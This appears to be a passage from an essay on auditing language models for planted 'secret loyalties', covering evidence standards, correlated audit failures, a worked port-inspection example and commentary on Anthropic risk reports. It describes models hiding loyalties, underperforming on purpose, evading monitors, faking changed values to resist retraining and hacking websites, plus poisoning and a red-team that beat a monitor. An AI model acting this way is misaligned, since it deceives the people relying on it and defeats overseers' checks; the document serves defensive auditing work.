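The claim has to specify the principal, the kind of work and the limits on later training. For a model that advises port inspectors, the claim might be: "The model favours shipping line *A* over comparable lines by at most 3 percentage points, and 1,000 steps of ordinary update training do not change this." The developer should write down in advance what evidence would invalidate each step of the argument, because bad results are easy to explain away afterwards.

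| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested model is the one people will use. | An outside body holds a hash of the tested weights. | The hashes differ, or the developer updates the model after the tests. |
| Investigators have identified the loyalty correctly. | Matched tests, and training records that explain how it got in. | The model favours *A* in work that nobody had linked to the loyalty. |
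| The loyalty no longer shows. | New conversations with varied wording and conditions. | The upper bound on the effect exceeds the limit for some kind of conversation. |
| It does not return. | Reversal, continued-training and relearning tests. | The effect comes back at some check, and again when the auditor repeats it. |
| The tests would expose a dormant loyalty. | A blind trial on planted models. | The auditors miss many of the suppressed loyalties. |
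| Nobody with a stake in the result controlled the evidence. | A record of who chose and ran each test, and with what tools. | A suspect could pick the tests, edit the logs or train the judge model. |

All six steps have to be correct, so small doubts add up. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26% if the errors are independent, and can be as high as 30% if they aren't.

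Different kinds of evidence support different claims, and the table below ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it can support |
| --- | --- |
| The model's denial, or a probe that detects nothing | None on its own |
| New conversations that meet the known condition | Known condition |
| A large, varied sample of matched conversations | Average rate, for that mix of conversations |
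| Reversal, continued-training and relearning tests | Further training, for the inputs and training that the auditor sampled |
| A rebuild from a trusted checkpoint, with documented data and random numbers | Clean equivalence |

The second column omits the claim about every input because no set of tests can establish it for a language model. Rebuilding the model without the training that planted the loyalty comes closest, though the new model may still have an ordinary bias towards *A*.

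### When two results share a weakness

Two audits are independent if learning that one missed a loyalty doesn't make it more likely that the other missed it too. In practice, audits often have some weakness in common. Let *c* be the chance that a common weakness defeats all of them at once, and *m* the chance that each one misses for reasons of its own. Then

Pr(all *k* audits miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ

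With *c* at 5% and *m* at 20%, one audit misses a loyalty 24% of the time, and two audits both miss it 8.8% of the time. Five audits all miss it 5.03% of the time, and more audits cannot bring that figure below 5%. After the first two or three audits, reducing *c* is a better use of effort than running more.

Audit results that agree may share the same error. An auditor who tests a model twice may guess the same wrong principal both times, and two methods developed on the same test models may both rely on a quirk of those models. A compromised tool is worse, because it can affect evidence that looks unrelated. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess new models. If one of those models had a secret loyalty, it could pass the loyalty on to a new model and then overlook it, so that the data filter, the monitor and the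 audit all failed together.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April, considers whether a Claude model might tamper with its scoring of transcripts. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on the scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed and no sign of tampering. Anthropic also tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would ignore bad behaviour by another copy of itself, but it relied largely on Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. The randomly chosen transcripts are better evidence, because a disloyal scorer could not have influenced which ones staff read.

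The same document has an example of methods that fail for different reasons. Anthropic had trained a test model to start inserting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the harmful behaviour, but the system that monitors models at work caught it, and the tools that screen training data flagged the data behind it. However, this was a single model, and nobody had trained it to avoid mentioning what it did.

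### Deciding about the port model

Suppose a port authority uses the model mentioned above to choose which ships to inspect. The figures here are invented. When a safety report is ambiguous, the model recommends inspecting ships of the state-owned line *A* 22 percentage points less often than those of a comparable line *B*. For a clean model of the same family, the difference is 2 points. The developer trains the model on 3,000 corrected examples, and an outside auditor tests whether the difference is now at most 3 points.

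| Test | Treated model | Clean control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous reports with new wording | 0.4 points, upper bound 1.6 | Similar | Pass |
| Accident summaries and procurement advice | 1.1 points, upper bound 2.4 | Similar | Pass |
| Probe trained before treatment | No signal | No signal | Uninformative |
| Ordinary update training | 6.8 points at step 300, 6.1 when repeated, 1.2 at step 1,000 | Never above 1.5 points | Fail |
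| Learning loyalty to *A* | 700 examples | 1,900 examples | Fail |
| Learning loyalty to *B* | 1,800 examples | 1,900 examples | Normal |

The company points out that the effect had disappeared again by step 1,000, but a real update might stop at step 300. The model relearned its loyalty to *A* almost three times as fast as the clean control learned it, but it learned loyalty to *B* hardly faster than the control did. The results support the known-condition and average-rate claims but refute the further-training claim, so the loyalty is suppressed.

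What the company should do next also depends on the stakes. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes how Anthropic divides a risk into three factors. They are the probability *P* that the problem exists, the expected harm *H* if it does, and the fraction *u* of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Adding the cost of each option gives

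total cost = *P* × *H* × *u* + cost of the option

Suppose *H* is $200 million over two years, and the auditor puts the probability of a dormant loyalty at 60%.

| Option | *P* | *u* | Expected harm | Cost of the option | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 60% | 80% | $96m | – | $96m |
| Restricted use | 60% | 10% | $12m | $20m | $32m |
| Rebuild from a clean checkpoint | 2% | 80% | $3.2m | $18m | $21.2m |
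| Retirement | – | – | – | $45m | $45m |

The company should rebuild the model and restrict the old one in the meantime. It should freeze the old model's weights, because an update could revive the loyalty. People should decide every case that involves *A*. The old model also should not write, score or filter training data for other models, including its own replacement.

The choice would change to restricted use if the checkpoint's hash did not match the outside copy and retraining from scratch cost $110 million, because restricted use would then be cheapest. If the port authority also could not enforce the restrictions, so that 30% of the harm still occurred, restricted use would cost $56 million and retirement would be better.

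If the model had passed the two tests it failed, releasing it would have an expected cost of $160 million × *P*, where *P* is the probability that the loyalty survived treatment. Release would then be better than rebuilding only if *P* were below about 13%. If the auditor had put *P* at 50% before testing, a clean result would bring it that low only if the audit catches at least 85% of dormant loyalties. The auditor would need a blind trial to find out whether it does.

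This calculation suits a biased inspection model. It is much less useful for a model that could help someone seize control of a state, because even the 2% that remains after a rebuild may be too much. The rebuilt model would also need restrictions.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's 2026 reports make a similar argument about misalignment, mostly accidental misalignment. The February *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by the company's models to be "very low but not negligible". Its argument had four parts: experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, that model's inability to undermine the assessment, and its limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down.

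In the April update, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview has no dangerous coherent goals. This conclusion depends largely on the model being bad at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, it completed a hidden side task undetected in about 3.8% of attempts when it reasoned at length, up from almost none for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that the model could have performed badly on purpose, though it thought this unlikely.

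Anthropic keeps its audits and monitors out of training, though it disclosed that a technical error had let the programs that score the model see its written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. It does not know whether this changed how the model reasons. When an audit or monitor exposes a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test that recreates the problem and try fixes on it. They take the corrective training data from a third source. A developer trying to remove a secret loyalty could do the same to keep the original audit a fair test.

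According to the update, Anthropic considers its auditing better evidence against a goal that affects most of a model's behaviour than against one that appears only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic also cannot definitively rule out data poisoning, although it has safeguards against most such attacks. In February, according to NDTV, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 had already described backdoors from deliberate poisoning as "especially difficult to catch".

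Poisoning by someone with inside knowledge would be even harder to catch. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models. The system caught almost none of the attacks that used the researcher's best strategy. Anthropic says its monitoring depends partly on models lacking information about its weaknesses, and that poisoned data could contain instructions for exploiting them. It thinks anyone is very unlikely to try this, but an employee planting a loyalty might know the weaknesses and have a reason to include such instructions.

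The primary source for August is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. None of the eight pathways to harm in the February and August reports, or the six in the April update, is loyalty to a person or state. The August report comes closest in its eighth claim, which is that deliberately engineered misalignment, a category that includes secret loyalties, poses a low risk. Anthropic uses this claim to justify analysing only misalignment that arises naturally.

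It gives two reasons for the claim: a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection, and few people would want to engineer a catastrophe because people act in their own interests. thezvi also guesses that the risk is low, but doubts both reasons. Someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended. The second reason is especially weak for secret loyalties, because the person who plants one expects to benefit from it.

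thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This was a failure to notice visible actions, which should be easier to spot than a dormant loyalty.

### Is a loyalty easier to defend against than accidental misalignment?

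Banerjee gives five reasons for thinking so. One is that a method for installing loyalties may also reveal how to detect them. Defenders can run the method and study the traces it leaves, and an attacker needs a way to check that the installation worked. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since it shows only that such a detector is possible. The attacker also has an easier task than the auditor. Whoever planted the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models could confirm it with a handful of conversations, but their audit revealed it only when the questions named the principal.

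Banerjee also expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical research. The attackers would have to describe what they want in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its staff's conversations with these systems for such requests. The best objection is that an insider might control the monitoring, so it works better against a junior employee than against a chief executive. A company leader, whom Banerjee counts among the most likely culprits, could have the requests deleted, choose a friendly auditor or find out which tests the model will face.

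Models from several companies could also check one another, since one principal is unlikely to compromise them all, whereas accidental misalignment may affect every company for the same reasons. But companies train on much of the same public text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A principal who planted text this way could compromise several models at once, though perhaps only by giving them a crude loyalty. Banerjee also thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, leaving no comparable model to check its own.

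Another advantage is that defenders need to catch each principal only once. They can then dismiss or prosecute the culprit and retrain with more confidence, whereas a flawed training process may keep producing misaligned models. This works only if investigators can trace the loyalty to the right person. An engineer's account may lead them to the engineer but not to whoever gave the orders, and a state can recruit someone else. Banerjee accepts that state attackers are hard to keep out.

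Finally, there are few plausible principals, so auditors can test for each one. But Petri's failure at level 4 showed that knowing the principal's name may not be enough. Auditors also need the activation condition, and nobody has a short list of plausible conditions to test.

Banerjee argues that, to make a loyalty survive the rest of training, an attacker would also train the model to resist changes to its values and to pretend to have changed when it suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. Accidental misalignment is not designed to resist removal in this way. Such resistance may be difficult to build, since many planted behaviours have disappeared after a little untargeted training, but a developer who encounters it should not rely on further training to remove the loyalty. Rebuilding the model avoids the problem because it discards the weights.

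Banerjee's case is therefore stronger for preventing loyalties than for removing them. Watching staff and punishing culprits can deter an attack, but neither helps show that a treated model is clean. Comparing the model's work with that of other companies' models does help, as long as the loyalty affects the work being compared.

### Auditors, shared control and several vendors

An outside auditor is useful only if the developer can't control what the auditor sees and publishes. METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much the terms vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the August report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic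 could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but readers can't assume Anthropic would have allowed a damning review to be published. METR expects different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

An auditor checking for secret loyalties should have the model's weights, its training records and a clean control model. The auditor should also keep some tests secret and be free to publish a failure. Someone other than the suspected executives has to appoint the auditor. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might do this, as it can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report.

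Dividing control of training among several people would make a loyalty harder to plant and make evidence that one had been removed more convincing. No single person should be able to change the training data, the stored weights or the written principles that guide the model's training. Each change should need approval from separate teams and be recorded in a log that none of them can edit. Anthropic plans a similar system called "eyes on everything", which would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. The company intends to have this in place by the time AI can greatly speed up AI research. If its own models analyse the logs, the system will have the weakness described earlier, so another company's model or a human team should check a random sample of them.

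Buyers can protect themselves by using models from several vendors. The port authority could send each ambiguous safety report to three models and follow the majority, so that one disloyal model could not decide a case alone. It should also record whom each disagreement favours. Three honest models might disagree on one report in ten, and a loyalty that affects only *A*'s ships would hardly change that rate. The authority would notice much sooner that one model kept departing from the other two in *A*'s favour but not in *B*'s.
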